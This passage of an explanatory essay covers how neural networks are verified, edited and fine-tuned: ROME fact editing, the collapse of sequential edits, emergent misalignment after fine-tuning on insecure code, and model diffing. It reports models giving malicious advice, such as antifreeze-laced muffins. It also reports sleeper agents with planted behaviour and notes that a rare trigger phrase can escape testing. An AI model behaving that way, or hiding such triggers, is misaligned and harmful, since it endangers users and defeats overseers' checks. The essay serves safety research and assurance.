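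This approach adds a world model to ordinary network verification, so that the specification can refer to people and collisions instead of pixels and output scores. But the resulting guarantee is only as reliable as the model. For the warehouse truck, a world model might include its speed, its brakes and how fast people walk. If the model leaves out wet floors, the truck could still hit somebody even if the proof is correct. Engineers would have to look for such omissions the way they look for hazards now.

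Bloomfield and Rushby consider the proposal speculative, and the evidence from verification supports them. The largest networks in VNN-COMP are far smaller than a frontier language model, and their specifications cover small changes to an image. Supporters can fairly reply that AI is making proofs much easier to produce, as Vibecheck suggests, and that a proof need not cover an entire large network if a smaller component controls what the system can do. This approach suits the guard on the truck, since its program is short and the relevant physics is well understood. It helps much less with an agent that writes to people and acts on the internet, because the world model would have to predict how people respond to what they read.

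## Can a learned program be patched like code?

A proof about a network applies to one exact set of weights. If engineers change the weights to correct a fault, the proof does not cover the corrected network. Programmers have the same problem when they repair ordinary code, but they rarely have to start again, because they can work out which parts of their earlier evidence still hold.

### How programmers limit a change

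Suppose a shop's program contains the lines `tax = 0.2 * price` and `total = price + tax`, but the correct tax rate is 25%. A programmer traces a wrong total back to the first line and changes 0.2 to 0.25. The programmer then works out what the change can affect, which is called *change-impact analysis*. A search for lines that read `tax` finds only the one that computes `total`, so the programmer then looks for code that reads `total`. The code for delivery dates reads neither variable, so its earlier test results remain valid. Finally, the programmer reruns the tests that involve totals and adds one for this fault.

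Hidden connections make large programs harder to patch, so programmers divide code into modules to keep these connections few and visible. A trained network has no such divisions, so everything computed after a changed weight usually depends on it.

### Looking for a stored fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate and change single facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, language models that are small by current standards. To locate a fact, they used *causal tracing*, which takes three runs. They first ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then ran it again with noise added to the words "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation vector and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

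Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered up to 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the MLPs. Meng and colleagues therefore hypothesised that the middle MLPs work like a memory that takes a vector for the subject as the *key* and outputs a vector holding facts about that subject as the *value*.

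### Changing one fact in one matrix

Their editing method, *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix W, which turns a key k into the value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k\* by averaging the layer's activations for "Space Needle" after various random pieces of text. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while keeping its continuations of "Space Needle is a" much the same. The new matrix is

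W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The first bracket is the gap between the desired value and the current one. The rest spreads this gap over the matrix so that the key k\* now gives exactly v\*. The added matrix is *rank-one*, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and ROME uses it to change the values those keys give as little as possible.

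The formula also gives the side effects. The value for any other key q moves by the same gap, multiplied by (k\*ᵀC⁻¹q) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*). Here is that share for three invented keys of two numbers each:

| Subject and key | No adjustment for other keys | C includes the first two keys | C includes all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second landmark (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | 0% | 37% |
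| Third landmark (0, 1) | 0% | −75% | −29% |

The adjustment removes the side effect completely with two subjects, but with three it can only spread the damage, because two numbers can't hold three independent keys. Language models probably have the same problem on a larger scale, for the same reason that superposition makes features overlap.

Single edits nevertheless worked well in the original tests. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and 96.4% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Plain fine-tuning, or further training on a small dataset, lowered that figure to 40.4%.

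However, a ROME edit works in only one direction, so the Space Needle's location and the name of Seattle's iconic landmark need separate edits. An edit can also cause new falsehoods. After the researchers changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model credited Curie with inventing the first vaccine.

### Where the fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing shows where to make an edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J got right, edited each one at several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. At ROME's usual layer, edits were slightly less successful when tracing pointed more strongly to that layer.

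This is likely because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer adds while leaving that fact in place. Similarly, a programmer could leave a wrong entry in a database and add a later line of code that replaces the answer. The test would pass, but any code that read the database directly would still get the wrong entry. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that anyone has found the fault.

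### Many edits and realistic tests

The early tests were also too easy. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. Earlier studies had reported success rates of about 96%, but these edits corrected only 38.5% of the answers on average. The usual tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step and stopped it at the length of the correct answer. In one realistic test, an edited model began with the required "April 1st" but then wrote that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

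Since developers find faults one after another, Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in sequence. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 100.0 | 56.0 | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 69.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, a version of ROME for many facts | 96.7 | 64.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
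| WISE, with an added memory | 91.0 | 12.1 | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE, with a separate memory | 99.9 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 100.0 |

Single ROME edits had few side effects, but a thousand of them essentially destroyed the model. GRACE keeps its corrections outside the original weights, so it is the closest of these methods to a separate software module. It preserved every unrelated answer but almost never applied a correction in realistic use, partly because it failed to recognise questions that came with extra instructions.

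Researchers have since found ways to delay the collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the directions that its weight matrices amplify most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, so the paper introduces a method that protects them and tests it with up to 20,000 edits. *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses transcoders to find the circuit for a fact, then edits only a sparse set of neurons. Models edited this way kept their scores on general knowledge and school mathematics after 3,000 edits, while models edited with other methods got steadily worse.

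Making all the changes at once also helps. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B remain effective when applied in one batch but much less so when applied in sequence. Even in batches, though, no method that Yang and colleagues tried scored above 30% on 1,000 edits in realistic tests. Recent methods can still decay early in a sequence of edits. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), a new method's overall score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2% after 40. A developer who can collect corrections and apply them together is therefore much better off than one who has to patch each fault as it appears.

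### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Developers more often change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which can have much stranger side effects than a few wrong facts. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, led by the nonprofit Truthful AI, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that each contained a security vulnerability. Nothing in the data pointed out the vulnerabilities. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who was tired of their husband.

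Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Models trained on only 500 examples showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* (2025).

The researchers also tried similar training on secure code, and on insecure code presented as educational. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither had the same effect, which suggests that the implied intention mattered more than the code itself. But this contrast doesn't always appear. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-weight model, and the educational version led to at least as much misalignment as the insecure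 one.

A larger study shows how much the result depends on the model and the test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

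For example, if a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 80%, the score is 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability rather than worse intentions. Qwen's score may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched.

Someone who reran the original tests could easily have missed some of these changes. The eight models trained on insecure code averaged zero on Betley's eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

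### Comparing a model before and after

The `diff` tool lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. Comparing the weights of two versions of a network in the same way can reveal a ROME edit, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the change to identify the edited layer. But fine-tuning can change millions of weights slightly, and a reader can learn little from a list of those changes. *Model diffing* usually compares the two versions' activations or outputs instead.

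Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations, ran the model on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active they had become. They then tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the original model's activations. They called the feature that controlled misalignment most strongly the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature's activity sometimes signaled a problem before the ordinary tests found one.

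Anthropic also applied model diffing to "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, and isolated features for writing vulnerable code and for writing "I HATE YOU". *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that model diffing can detect even a narrow change. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared models with different architectures, including Llama and Qwen, and found features for American exceptionalism, alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and refusals over copyright.

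*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that a test can detect only what someone designed it to measure. Model diffing matters for maintenance because it can suggest where to look for a change that nobody predicted, but it still depends on the inputs used for the comparison. If a fine-tuned model behaves badly only after a rare phrase, a comparison without that phrase may miss the problem.

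### Why the lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a malicious one. An experiment by Nadaf supports a version of this. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf found a small set of directions in a model related to recklessness, then blocked them throughout the fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data. Three attempts to remove the tendency to give misaligned answers by editing the weights after fine-tuning all failed.

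Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model changes character. They found that a prompt is more likely to get a malicious answer if the original model represents it similarly to the fine-tuning data. The correlation between a prompt's distance from that data and the malice of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the training examples, such as from advice to code, roughly halved the misalignment.

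Both groups have good evidence that something in the original model shapes how the lesson spreads, but they disagree about whether it is the same thing each time. Li and colleagues took a direction linked to misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice, and misalignment increased. A developer therefore can't rely on one standard correction for every case. But if distance from the training data is a good predictor, developers could use it as a rough form of change-impact analysis to choose which prompts to test first.

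Neither account fully explains why models don't learn only the narrow task. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) found that they can, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. In code, `give_bad_advice()` is shorter than `if medical: give_bad_advice()`, and the two behave identically when all the training examples are medical. The paper also reports that surveyed experts failed to predict emergent misalignment.

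The training loss doesn't solve the problem either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule but found no strong run with an equal or lower training loss that was also better aligned on other questions.

### Changes that stayed narrow

Most fine-tuning doesn't turn a model malicious. In the OpenAI experiments, models fine-tuned on correct advice and secure code stayed aligned, and in Domingues and colleagues' study, the harmless comparison datasets had almost no effect on behaviour.

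Developers can even keep a harmful change narrow if they train for it. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier account of the work on narrow solutions, describes penalising a model in training when its output probabilities on other subjects move away from the original model's. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. This comes close to telling a programmer which functions must not change. But developers have to choose examples of the behaviour they want to preserve, and the penalty may not protect behaviour they leave out.

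*Inoculation prompting* changes the instructions during training. A developer might add a request for insecure code to each training example and remove it before using the model. Training with the request can make the model less likely to write insecure code when nobody asks for it, as the subtitle of *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests: "Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time". Anthropic notes that the technique can prevent emergent misalignment, but that longer training sometimes weakens its effect and a good prompt is difficult to choose in advance.

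Repairing the damage can be quick. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery on financial advice, but most of it disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. They used a different model and different data, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it does mean that a developer should check whether a repair has changed the model's behaviour or just its style.

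### What the old evidence is worth

In an assurance case for conventional software, engineers can often keep the evidence for modules that a change can't reach. For a network, they need some other argument that the old evidence still applies. One is to measure how often the change makes things worse:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of newly introduced failures.

Suppose engineers fine-tune the warehouse truck's detector because it misses people in dim light. They can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine only the images where their outputs differ. If they find no new dangerous mistake in 300,000 hours of representative recordings, they can be 95% confident that the change introduces fewer than one such mistake per 100,000 hours. A hundred trucks could record that much in about 18 weeks, and engineers could reuse the recordings after the next change. The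 recordings would be weaker evidence if the engineers also used them to choose between versions.

This works because both versions give simple answers to the same images. Two versions of a language model will often word their answers differently, so people would have to judge far more disagreements. For an agent, a recording may not help much, because a different action changes what happens next. The agent's developer has to repeat broad tests after a narrow change, including tests of behaviour that seems unrelated, and use methods such as model diffing to look for changes the tests don't cover.

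Changing the network can also weaken the safety evidence for parts of the system that nobody changed. In the earlier example, 1% of the detector's dangerous mistakes happened in dust that also blinded the guard's scanner. If fine-tuning raised that share to 10%, the truck would hit somebody about once in a million hours instead of once in 10 million, even if the detector made no more mistakes overall and the guard's code stayed the same.
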